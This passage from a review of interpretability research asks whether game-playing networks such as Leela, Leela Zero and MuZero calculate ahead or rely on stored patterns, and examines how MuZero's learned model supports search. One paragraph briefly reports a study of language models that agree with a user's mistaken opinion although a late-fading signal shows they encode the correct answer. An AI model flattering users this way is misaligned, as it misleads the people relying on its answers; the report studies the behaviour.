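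Steering at layer 2 gives more specific evidence of an override. It recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set, but the correct move's log odds stayed close to their values without steering through the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain appeared in the final layer. The steering therefore mainly weakened the final layer's suppression of the correct move, rather than helping the middle layers find it.

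Puzzles are positions where a bold move wins. In ordinary positions the same move often loses material for nothing, so these results don't mean that Leela should play less cautiously in general.

### Whether the training target is at fault

Leela's policy is trained to match the results of search, not to solve puzzles. If the search itself favoured safe moves in these positions, the network would be doing what it was trained to do. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran a new search on every puzzle with the settings that produced the network's training data, including the random noise. The searches on forgotten puzzles stopped after a median of 861 visits.

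The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles. These positions probably never appeared in training, but if they had, the training target would therefore have pushed the network toward the correct move.

The researchers also measured how well the policies from the last two layers match the target, using the cross-entropy from AlphaZero's loss. Lower values are better.

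| Puzzles | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 1.716 | 2.223 |
| Solved | 1.026 | 0.523 |

The final layer makes the match worse on forgotten puzzles and much better on solved ones. Across both sets, the average is about 1.21 for layer 13 and 0.98 for the output, so the final layer helps overall even on these difficult tactics. Gradient descent adjusts one set of weights for all positions, so a layer that improves most of them can lower the loss even if it makes some worse. The objective is sound here, but the network generalises from it imperfectly.

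### How external search repairs the choice

During a game, Leela's external search can correct the error because it applies the value head to the position after the correct move, where the win is usually clear.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine with its default settings and counted how often it played the correct first move, using either its normal policy or one taken from layer 13. Both versions used the usual value head. A node is roughly one position in the search tree, and with a single node the engine plays the policy's top move.

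| Puzzles | Policy from | 1 node | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Output | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | Layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved | Output | 100% | 99.98% | >99.99% | >99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Solved | Layer 13 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

The 0% and 100% success rates at one node follow from how the team chose the puzzles. With 8 nodes, search already solves more than half of the forgotten puzzles. Because of the final layer, the normal engine needs nearly 32 nodes on these puzzles to reach the success rate that the layer 13 policy reaches with 8. On solved puzzles, the final layer reduces the search needed, but only at the smallest node limits.

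When Leela searches hundreds of nodes per move, the choice of layer hardly matters. An experimenter would therefore learn little about these failures from the full engine's play, and has to remove the search to see them.

### What a look-ahead mechanism predicts about behaviour

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that identifying an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do. In forgotten puzzles, an experimenter who found the future rook or queen move in the activations and confirmed its effect by patching would still predict the wrong first move. The mechanism is one of several influences on the output, and its effect depends on how strongly the others oppose it.

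A wrong move also doesn't show that the network failed to look ahead. Counting solved puzzles can therefore underestimate how often the network looks ahead. Examining only solved puzzles can overestimate how often look-ahead decides the move.

Some language models show a similar pattern. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) gave a small Llama model a classification task with misleading labels in the prompt's examples. The logit lens found the correct answer almost every time at layers 9 to 11, but by layer 14 it never did. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), language models failed to count characters even though probes could read the count from their activations. The feed-forward part of the final layer caused most of the failure.

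This pattern does not appear in every model. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) examined models that agree with a user's mistaken opinion. In two smaller models, the signal for the correct answer peaked before the final layer and then weakened, but in Llama-3.1-70B it kept growing through the final layer.

The main open question about Leela is how it overrides the right move. Sandmann and colleagues show that steering against caution recovers many solutions, but they have not identified which components in the late layers apply the caution or how they do it. Stockfish's terms are also only stand-ins for whatever features the network uses, and they describe the position one move ahead.

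The researchers found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks of various sizes, but ran their interventions on only one of the networks. All of these networks normalise the running total, and no Leela network with the more common arrangement exists for comparison. The researchers therefore could not separate the effects of this design from those of chess itself.

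## Whether memorised multi-move patterns could explain the evidence

Leela's network could store information about the rook's arrival on h4 without working through the moves that lead there. It may have learned the sacrifice, the capture and the mate as a single pattern. A user of the discussion site LessWrong, p.b., argued this in 2024, first in comments on a post about the paper by Jenner and colleagues and then with an experiment on Leela.

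### Patterns that span several moves

In p.b.'s account, a network first learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop controls g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-file. This crude pattern sometimes fails, for example when a black bishop on d2 can move back to h6 and block the mate, or when a black knight on g2 can guard h4. With more training, the network learns these exceptions.

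The refined pattern depends on whether the rook can safely reach h4, so the network has to gather information about that square. Patching h4 would then make the knight move less likely, and a probe might well predict the rook's destination, as Jenner and colleagues found. According to p.b., patching and probing cannot separate the two explanations even in principle. Any network that judges these positions correctly must process information about h4, and the experiments do not show how the network obtained it.

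Look-ahead, as p.b. defines it, is a general procedure that predicts moves, goes through the resulting positions and assesses them. Suppose a piece blocks the mate on h4, and no training position had such a block. A pattern-based network would still play the sacrifice, even if it had computed that the bishop could reach h6, whereas a network that followed the moves would discover the block. Jenner's definition is looser. It requires only that the network represent specific future moves and use them, so a stored pattern that includes the rook move could meet it.

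Jenner answered that memorisation and general algorithms are two ends of a continuum. A network might learn about the blocked mate only for a rook on h4, or for any rook on the h-file, or for rook mates everywhere. It might even use the same mechanism when a rook traps a queen. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because its attention heads seem to do the same thing in many positions. To p.b., the breadth of a pattern didn't matter, because calculation gives near certainty even about a combination the player has never seen, and there are so many deep combinations that almost every one is new.

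Unlike a network that recalls memorised patterns, one that calculates should handle unfamiliar positions and find longer combinations harder. Its estimate of its winning chances should rise sharply when it finds the win.

### A test on composed chess problems

To test these predictions, p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers usually design problems so that the solution is hard to guess, and the positions look unlike those in Leela's training games. p.b. removed problems with invented rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these, White was winning easily and the only difficulty was finding the fastest mate, which Leela's training does not reward. A final filter kept the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten of White's moves.

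Leela's policy head chose the correct first move in just over half of the mate problems, and it solved deeper mates more often overall. The value head gave White a winning chance of about 40% in the mates that Leela solved, whatever their depth, and about 30% in those it missed. White's true winning chance was 100% in both groups. Even in solved problems, the average estimate fell to zero when White was far enough behind in material, although a player who had seen the mate would ignore the material.

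This suggested to p.b. that Leela recognises several tactical motifs that might add up to a winning attack, without calculating whether they do. p.b. conceded that the results also fit a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead, but still ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles.

The result on depth is the weakest part of this case. As p.b. pointed out, short problems probably have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves in which to create an effect. The effects of depth and surprise may therefore cancel out. The trend is reversed in ordinary mating puzzles, where the results of Miłosz and colleagues suggest that BT4 finds the first move of a mate in three about 94% of the time, but of a mate in five only about 75%. We would expect this decline if the network calculates, but a pattern-based network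 could show it too, because longer patterns are also likely to be rarer in training.

### Jenner's reply and the value estimate

Jenner thought that many of the problems were too hard for Leela and that it often got the first move right by luck, because the move looked natural and Leela could choose it without finding the line that made it win. In that case, a low estimate of White's chances would be unsurprising. His own team had discarded puzzles that a much weaker network could solve, so that a correct first move was better evidence that Leela had found the tactic. Filtering with a weaker network had also occurred to p.b., who expected critics to object that it selected exactly the problems that such networks are bad at.

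Later results give Jenner's reply some support. On puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues filtered with a weak network, the value head was much more confident when Leela solved the puzzle than when the correct move led only in a middle layer, a gap about four times as large as p.b.'s. But the two groups contain different positions, and the solved ones may simply have looked better for the player from the start. Look-ahead also operates in most of these unsolved puzzles. If the same is true of composed problems, comparing solved with unsolved ones does not cleanly separate positions with look-ahead from positions without it.

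By the end of the exchange, the two agreed more than their conclusions suggest. Jenner found it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. But he objected to ruling out a larger role based on one unusual set of problems. He later told Filan that look-ahead probably always runs to some extent, but that heuristics are sometimes enough for the network to find the right move without it.

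Jenner and p.b. still differed over what counts as an algorithm. For p.b., an algorithm requires a turning point in training, after which the network discards stored knowledge and relies on a general procedure, as sometimes happens in small networks trained on toy tasks. Jenner described a range from a literal look-up table to brute-force search with no heuristics, and saw no such point on it.

### How a Go network reads ladders

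Go offers a clearer case in which a network could either calculate or use a shortcut. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture some stones, the defender extends them by one, and the attacker threatens again. The stones form a staircase across the board until they reach the edge and the attacker captures them. If the defender already has a stone on the path, called a ladder breaker, it can let the group escape. Human beginners learn to follow the staircase in their heads.

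*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) studied how Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, evaluates ladders. Like Leela's chess network, its policy network learned from the results of tree search. The network has 40 layers with 256 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Du built 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether there was a ladder breaker. The average log probability of continuing the ladder was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, which correspond to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%.

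Du then copied activations from the boards with a breaker into the runs without one, and measured how much of this difference each patch reproduced:

effect = (patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)

All three quantities are log probabilities. Patching channel 118 in the first five layers alone had an effect of 79.9%, enough to lower a probability of 39.7% to about 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%.

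Each layer can carry information at most two points in any direction, so in Du's example a breaker could not affect the ladder move in fewer than four layers. The network's answer appeared almost as soon as the information could arrive, which leaves little room for playing out the ladder move by move. Channel 118 also behaved almost identically when Du moved a stone so that there was no ladder, although the policy changed completely. The channel seems to register a stone in the relevant direction, while other parts of the network determine whether the stone matters.

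Other channels appeared to play out the ladder when Du plotted their activations, but patching showed that they had no causal role in the judgement. Du concluded that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics, not internal search. Its judgement was also much worse for ladders that started unusually short or long, as a learned shortcut's would be. Du suspects that long ladders are rare in training because players seldom play them out.

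The conclusion applies only to simple ladders with a single breaking stone, where checking along a diagonal gives the same answer as playing out the moves. A chess sacrifice usually has no such geometric shortcut. Still, training on search results can produce a shortcut for a task that people solve by looking ahead, as it did in Leela Zero.

Shortcuts of this kind can fail badly in rare positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that errors with ladders persist even with thousands of search steps per move, and that the developers of KataGo, another leading Go program, fixed them by adding a hand-written ladder module to the network's input. Go networks also misjudge large groups of stones that form a circle. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that information travels around the circle and the network cannot detect when that information has returned to its starting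 point. If he is right, the mechanism falls between a stored pattern and a correct algorithm, because it handles groups of many shapes but fails on one that seldom occurs in training.

### Chess networks in unfamiliar positions

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's best move. They excluded from the training data every position in which a side had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on those positions and on others unlike its training data.

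| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with familiar sets of pieces | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the removed sets | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with familiar sets | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

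The puzzle results count against memorisation of whole positions. The network completely solved 54.7% of the puzzles with removed sets, compared with 58.8% of the familiar ones. In all four of its illegal first moves on the unfamiliar puzzles, it moved a piece that was shielding its own king. However, the filter removed sets of pieces, not tactics, and an ordinary mating pattern can occur on a board with three queens. The larger drop on game positions is hard to interpret, because a side with several queens often has many winning moves and the network may choose a different one from Stockfish.

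The weakness was clearer in whole games. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network scored 61% in standard chess, 36% in Chess960 and 15% in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish adapts better because it searches the same way whatever the starting position. Their network followed the rules in new settings but only partly adapted its strategy, which is easier to explain with learned patterns than with a general search. They did not examine its activations, so the tests do not show whether it looked ahead in the positions it handled well.

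Inconsistent evaluations of equivalent positions are limited evidence for stored patterns, because a system that searches can also be inconsistent if it relies on a learned value network at the end of each line. Rotating or reflecting the board does not change the value of a chess position without pawns or castling, so a calculation based on the rules should give the same result in every orientation. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) compared Leela's evaluations of equivalent boards for 200,000 generated positions of this kind. On a scale from −1 to 1, the evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Leela was running an external search of 400 nodes in these tests, and even eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6.

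Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained small language models of 25 million parameters on positions paired with their best moves. One model, trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions, found the right move in 81.7% of test positions from mates in one to three. Another, trained on 54,681 positions from Stockfish's games, did so in only 2.2%. Tang attributes the success of such models largely to pattern-matching. However, the second model was trained on less than 1/200 as many positions and made legal moves only 28.3% of the time, so we can infer little from its failure about how the first one works. The first model's score is still a warning that a small network can solve many short mates.

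### Reinforcement learning on tic-tac-toe

Similar questions arise for language models trained by reinforcement learning. Nagar and Tan (2026, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*) trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on tic-tac-toe, using exhaustive search to determine the best moves. The trained models chose a best move 27–76% of the time, compared with 0.4–8.0% for untrained models that had to answer in the same format. Yet even before training, probes could read whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, and training hardly changed how well they could read strategic situations, such as the need to block. In the model they studied most closely, training mainly changed which of these features dominated the middle layers. Patching in late-layer activations from another board produced that board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without patching.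 Nagar and Tan concluded that the models had learned to make better use of information in the prompt, not to reason strategically. However, they read activations only at the end of the prompt, so they could have missed calculation in the text that the models wrote before answering. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), a study of rhyming couplets, likewise reports that probes could read a future rhyme at the line break in large models from three families, but that only one model relied on that information there.

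### What stored patterns explain, and what they don't

Stored patterns explain Leela's uneven skill well. For example, Leela fails to find either mate in some of Cruz's hand-composed positions with two mating lines. These positions should be easier to solve by search than those with one winning move, since either move will do. Stored patterns also fit the specialised attention heads, some of which matter more for mates and others for other tactics.

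The same heads are evidence against the strictest form of this explanation, in which Leela stores each combination separately. In that case, there would be little reason for one head to carry information back from the third move in some puzzles and from the fifth in others. It would also be odd that blocking information from a future square does much more harm in the heads for the piece that will arrive there than in the heads for other pieces. But p.b. accepts that patterns can draw on general circuits, such as one that computes which squares a bishop can reach. A network could combine such circuits into flexible patterns without stepping through a line of play. Jenner's experiments therefore make a simple store of combinations unlikely but do not rule out this more flexible version.

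During their first exchange, p.b. proposed a thought experiment that could distinguish look-ahead from memorised patterns. An experimenter would train a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate, leaving one tactical motif out of the forced-mate examples but keeping it in the best-move examples. A network that follows its own predicted moves to the end should still recognise a mate that uses this motif, while one that relies on patterns should not, because it has never learned to connect the motif with mate.

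p.b. thought little or no success was likely. Jenner expected success with a narrow motif but was unsure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates, and thought the result would depend on how much computation the two outputs shared. A positive result would therefore be hard to interpret, since a pattern learned for choosing moves could also help predict mate without calculation. Failure would be more informative, as it would show that the network cannot use moves it already knows to find out where they lead. The other way forward p.b. saw was better interpretability methods, which have gone furthest with the Sokoban agent, where researchers have traced parts of the planning mechanism to the network's weights.

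## What MuZero's learned model knows and what its tree search adds

MuZero's search program does not have the rules of the game, so it uses a learned model to predict what each move leads to. This model is only one component of planning, which also requires something to propose sequences of moves and compare their results. In MuZero, a hand-written program outside the network does that, so the existence of the learned model is not evidence that the network searches internally.

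### Three learned functions

MuZero's model has three parts, which Schrittwieser and colleagues call functions:

- The representation function, *s*<sub>0</sub> = *h*(*o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>t</sub>), turns the observations so far (board positions or screen images) into a hidden state.
- The dynamics function, (*r*<sub>k</sub>, *s*<sub>k</sub>) = *g*(*s*<sub>k−1</sub>, *a*<sub>k</sub>), takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
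- The prediction function, (*p*<sub>k</sub>, *v*<sub>k</sub>) = *f*(*s*<sub>k</sub>), gives a policy and a value for a hidden state.

The number *k* counts imagined moves from the current position.

In its search tree, AlphaZero uses the game's rules to update the board after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero uses its learned model for all three tasks, although the program still removes illegal moves at the current position. The code that selects lines to extend, counts visits and backs up values is much the same as AlphaZero's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the source of the search model as the key difference between the two programs.

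### One decision, step by step

Suppose MuZero had to play the knight puzzle, in which White sacrifices a knight on g6 and checkmates with a rook on h4. The representation function takes the last 100 board positions and produces the hidden state *s*<sub>0</sub>, a stack of 256 grids of 8 × 8 numbers. The prediction function gives a probability for each move and a value for the position.

The search program then runs simulations. In one, it selects the knight move, and the dynamics function combines this move with *s*<sub>0</sub> to produce *s*<sub>1</sub>. From *s*<sub>1</sub>, the prediction function gives probabilities for Black's replies and a value, which the program backs up. A later simulation follows the knight move and adds the pawn capture, producing *s*<sub>2</sub>. Another adds the rook move and produces *s*<sub>3</sub>. Each simulation runs the dynamics and prediction functions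 at most once.

AlphaZero's program would detect the checkmate and back up the exact result. MuZero's program can't do this and depends on the prediction function to give *s*<sub>3</sub> a value close to a certain win. It may continue the line past the mate, so the model learns in training to keep predicting the same result after the game has ended. The program also can't reject an illegal reply inside the tree. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, this causes little trouble because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

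After choosing a move, the program discards the imagined states, and on the next turn the representation function starts again from the real board.

The search also allows a deeper computation than a single pass through the network. In board games, the representation and dynamics functions each have 16 residual blocks (small groups of layers), so computing *s*<sub>3</sub> takes 64 blocks. AlphaZero applies 20 blocks to each new position. MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that each use of the dynamics function may build on computation already stored in the tree. The extra depth is available only because the external program calls the dynamics function repeatedly. When MuZero plays from its policy alone, it runs *h* and *f* without the dynamics function.

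### The unrolled loss

To train the model, the program picks a position at time *t* in a recorded game and takes the next *K* moves that MuZero actually played. The representation function runs once, on the real position. The dynamics function then runs *K* times, once for each recorded move, without receiving any of the later positions. This is called unrolling the model. The loss compares the predictions at every step with what happened in the game:

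*l*<sub>t</sub>(θ) = Σ<sub>k=0…K</sub> [ ℓ<sub>r</sub>(*u*<sub>t+k</sub>, *r*<sub>k</sub>) + ℓ<sub>v</sub>(*z*<sub>t+k</sub>, *v*<sub>k</sub>) + ℓ<sub>p</sub>(π<sub>t+k</sub>, *p*<sub>k</sub>) ] + *c*‖θ‖²

The three terms in brackets measure errors in the reward, value and policy. *u* is the observed reward, *z* is the value target, and π is the set of probabilities from the real search at that point in the game. The last term penalizes large weights, as in AlphaZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues used *K* = 5.

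In board games the reward term drops out, and *z* is the result of the game. In Atari, *z* combines the next ten rewards with the search's own estimate of what follows:

*z*<sub>t</sub> = *u*<sub>t+1</sub> + γ*u*<sub>t+2</sub> + … + γ<sup>9</sup>*u*<sub>t+10</sub> + γ<sup>10</sup>ν<sub>t+10</sub>

The search supplies the value ν, and the discount γ, set at 0.997, makes later rewards count slightly less.

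If the knight puzzle came up in a training game, the network would have to predict the search's probabilities for Black's replies from the imagined state after the knight move. From the state after the capture, it would have to predict a high probability for the rook move and a win for White. But no term in the training loss compares a hidden state with the real board, so two positions could share a hidden state if they differed only in a detail that never affects the rewards, values or policies. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent because it must give the right values, but its states can take any form. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) describes MuZero's dynamics as learned implicitly, through these predictions.

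The loss terms for later steps (*k* > 0) train the representation function to produce a hidden state from which the dynamics function can predict the consequences of a given move. The recorded game supplies the moves, so the representation function does not have to predict them. The policy term at *k* = 0, which is the same as AlphaZero's, is the main part of the loss that trains the network to find the right move on the real board.

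### Imagined and observed states drift apart

MuZero can compute the hidden state for a future position either by predicting it from an earlier hidden state with the dynamics function, or by applying the representation function to the real position once it arrives. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) compared the two on MountainCar, a simple control task in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. The car's position and speed describe the situation completely, and the hidden state had only four or eight numbers, so the researchers could plot most of its variation in three dimensions.

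The representation function had largely recovered the two-dimensional layout of positions and speeds, although the loss doesn't require this. It had also stretched the layout so that states with similar values lay close together. But when the researchers followed one successful run through both the representation and dynamics functions, the observed and imagined paths separated into different regions of the hidden space. They saw this separation repeatedly in other experiments.

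This separation doesn't prove that the predictions were wrong, since the prediction function could learn to assign the same value to both regions. De Vries and colleagues tested the model more directly by "blindfolding" the agent, giving it a real observation only every n steps so that it had to rely on the dynamics function in between. All the agents still solved MountainCar with one observation every ten steps, even though training had unrolled the model for only three. With fewer observations, most began to fail.

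The researchers also tried adding a penalty for the distance between imagined and observed states:

Σ<sub>k</sub> ‖*h*(*o*<sub>t+k+1</sub>) − *s*<sub>k+1</sub>‖²

With this penalty, MuZero learned MountainCar faster. One version with a four-number hidden state solved it even with 200 steps between observations, the maximum length of an episode. However, the tests with gaps between observations used only a single run of each agent, and the penalty gave no benefit on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

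### Turning imagined states back into pictures

Guei and colleagues studied larger games by training a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a board or screen image. They trained models on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15×15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, and compared the decoded images with the real ones after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 imagined steps.

In the board games, the decoded stones stayed accurate for a few steps but were blurred by step 20. The Atari images were worse, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. Some of these objects were missing even when the hidden state came directly from the real screen. Guei and colleagues also ran the dynamics function from the first position to the end of a game. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded images still followed the true course of the game fairly well, which suggests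 the model had learned much of how a board changes. In Atari, the decoded images did not follow the true course of the game, but they stayed close to the real ones for five steps, the length used in training.

The training loss also included the decoder's errors, so training pushed the hidden states to hold information useful for redrawing the board. An ordinary MuZero model may hold less of this information. The decoder doesn't seem to have consistently changed how well MuZero plays. The Go model was rated 1089 with a decoder and 1000 without one, while the average Breakout score was 359 with a decoder and 383 without.

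Guei and colleagues also decoded the states inside a Gomoku search tree. The decoded boards were clear after legal moves but blurred after a stone was placed on an occupied point. Some branches continued after Black had completed five in a row. In one, White later made five in a row as well, but the predicted value still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. The model can therefore keep the information the search needs even after the decoded boards become unreliable.

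### Familiar and unfamiliar policies

Search is useful when it finds something better than the current policy, so the model also has to be accurate about moves that MuZero seldom plays. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He et al.) tested this on Cart Pole, Breakout, and a version of Lunar Lander without randomness. The researchers trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, and saved each agent at several points in training.

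They measured how well the model predicts the total reward from a sequence of *H* actions:

error = | Σ<sub>k=0…H−1</sub> γ<sup>k</sup>*r*<sub>t+k</sub> − Σ<sub>k=0…H−1</sub> γ<sup>k</sup>*r̂*<sub>t+k</sub> |

Here *r* is the true reward and *r̂* is the model's prediction. To evaluate a policy, they averaged the difference over the action sequences the policy would produce, then took the absolute value of that average.

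For MuZero's own policy, the model's error was close to zero over short sequences and grew with length. It was noticeable at 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and at 5 in Breakout, the lengths for which the researchers had unrolled the models in training. They then tested every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two games. In all three games, the error tended to be larger for sequences MuZero was less likely to play, and this trend seemed to get clearer with more training.

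Many unlikely action sequences are bad, so errors on them might not matter. He et al. therefore also tested models from one point in an agent's training on the same agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate on the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on the better policies that the agent learned later. If a model's predictions don't show that a policy is better, searching deeper in that model won't help find it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps were too few to reveal a difference in reward.

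To see how these errors affect planning, the researchers replaced MuZero's value network with random continuations inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model itself. They ran the search with the learned model and with the true one, testing each with the policy network's priors and with equal priors for all actions.

Without guidance from the policy network, search in the learned model partly worked in Cart Pole, though far less well than search in the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With guidance and enough simulations, it improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search in the true model did. In Breakout, it never did better than the policy network alone.

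Jinke He and colleagues conclude that the policy network in MuZero's search keeps it close to actions for which the model is accurate, in addition to saving time by directing simulations to promising actions. When they tested this directly on Cart Pole, the model made smaller errors on the action sequences that the search explored with the policy's guidance than on those it explored without it.

The experiment makes MuZero's search look weaker than it is in normal use, because random continuations are a poor substitute for a trained value network. Throughout training, the complete MuZero agents scored substantially higher with search than with their policy networks alone. But this improvement could come largely from the value network, so it does not show that the model is accurate. He and colleagues speculate that the model helps mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values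 and policies.

### How the search tolerates errors

The search does not rely on any single prediction. It chooses between moves by averaging the values of many imagined states, and Guei and colleagues argue that this compensates for much of the model's inaccuracy. If the true value of move *i* is μ<sub>i</sub> and each prediction has an error δ, the average after *n* visits is

*Q*<sub>i</sub> = μ<sub>i</sub> + (δ<sub>1</sub> + … + δ<sub>n</sub>)/*n*

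Suppose the true value is 0.50 and the value estimates for three imagined states are 0.70, 0.40 and 0.45. The largest error is 0.20, but the average is off by less than 0.02 because the errors partly cancel.

To test whether this happens in practice, the researchers averaged predicted values over 1, 15 or 30 successive states and compared the results for imagined and real states. In Go and Gomoku, search trees have an average depth of 15 with 400 simulations and 30 with more than 10,000. In Go, averages over 15 and 30 states had much smaller errors than single predictions. Gomoku showed a similar trend, with errors settling at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference, probably because the model's errors were mostly in the same direction. Such a bias need not harm play if it affects every move equally, since the ranking of moves stays the same.

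The search averages out the model's errors. Guei and colleagues describe this as planning that corrects errors, which is less accurate because the search cannot detect a wrong prediction. Averaging can therefore fail when errors build up in one direction. With more simulations, play improved in Go and Gomoku and stayed the same in Pong, but it got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman after several thousand. These were small models, trained with 16 or 18 simulations per move.

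The much larger models that Schrittwieser and colleagues trained showed a similar difference between Go and Atari. In Go, MuZero's search performed as well as a search using the true rules, even with 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as the searches used in training. In Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations.

### Where the search does most of its work

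MuZero uses its search to produce training targets, to choose moves in training games, and to choose the finished agent's moves. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated these uses by training versions of MuZero that used deep search for only some of them. Versions that did not use deep search for training targets got them by looking one step ahead. The eight test tasks were Sokoban, 9×9 Go, two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man and three tasks of controlling a simulated body. Scores run from 0 for an untrained agent to 100 for full MuZero.

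| Deep search used for | Median of eight tasks | Sokoban | 9×9 Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets only | 68.5 | 69.4 | 48.8 |
| Moves in training games only | 66.7 | 0.0 | 34.5 |
| Both, but not in final play | 90.3 | 88.1 | 55.5 |
| All three (full MuZero) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A version with no deep search had a median score of 46.7. So on most tasks, search helps mainly by improving what the network learns, and using it in final play adds only a small gain. Go is one exception. Full MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, but only 40% when it used search in training and not in play. Performance on Acrobot, a task that involves swinging up a jointed pendulum, also depended heavily on search in play.

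In Sokoban, performance depended heavily on the training target. When search chose the training moves but the targets came from looking only one step ahead, the policy scored zero. When the targets came from deep search, the policy scored 69.4, even though search never chose a move. An agent that used search in training but not in play solved 85% of levels, compared with 97% for full MuZero.

The search used in training did not have to be very deep. Hamrick and colleagues limited the training tree to one, two, three or five steps and tested the policy network without search. Two steps were enough for reasonable performance even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees helped in both. Depth made little difference on most other tasks, and in the simplified Pac-Man deeper trees made the policy worse.

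Giving the trained agent more search often didn't help. Across the seven tasks other than Go, MuZero scored 7.4 percentage points higher with its usual search than with no search during play. But increasing the search from its usual number of simulations per move to 625 lowered its median score by 4.7 points, although Sokoban and one other task improved slightly.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action at each depth and ignores the policy network. Performance collapsed, even with the true simulator in place of the learned model. In Sokoban, this search did much worse than the policy network alone. Errors in the model can't explain that, so the researchers attribute it to the value network, which is probably unreliable for states the policy seldom reaches. MuZero's search therefore depends on its policy network to avoid errors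 in both the model and the value estimates.

### Muesli and play without search

Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, went further and removed the tree search from both training and play. Muesli is an agent that learns a model like MuZero's but chooses its actions directly from the policy network. In training, it uses the model to look one step ahead, estimating the value of an action *a* as

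*q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*<sub>1</sub> + γ*v*<sub>1</sub>

where *r*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>1</sub> are the reward and value that the model predicts after the action. It then raises the probability of actions that do better than average and limits how far the policy can move in one update.

On 57 Atari games, Muesli had a median score of 1,041% and an improved version of MuZero had 1,047%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester's score is 100%. The two agents had very similar networks and the same amount of experience. The 6-point difference is well within the uncertainty of 40 points on each score.

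The model was useful even though Muesli never searched with it. Performance fell when the researchers trained the model to predict one step ahead instead of five, and fell further when they stopped training it to predict future policies. Muesli looks only one step ahead in either case, so the longer predictions must help in another way. Hessel and colleagues propose that learning to make them improves the representation that the model shares with the policy network. This supports He and colleagues' speculation about MuZero.

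Without search, Muesli won about 75% of its 9×9 Go games against Pachi. A comparable agent that used tree search in both training and play did better, and adding search to the trained Muesli agent closed part of the gap. As in Hamrick's results, search during play helps more in Go than in most Atari games.

### Does MuZero's policy look ahead?

Muesli weakens the argument that MuZero's policy has internalised the benefits of search. Its policy network matched MuZero's performance on Atari without a tree search to imitate, so a strong Atari policy doesn't require learning from search. The two networks may still reach similar scores in different ways.

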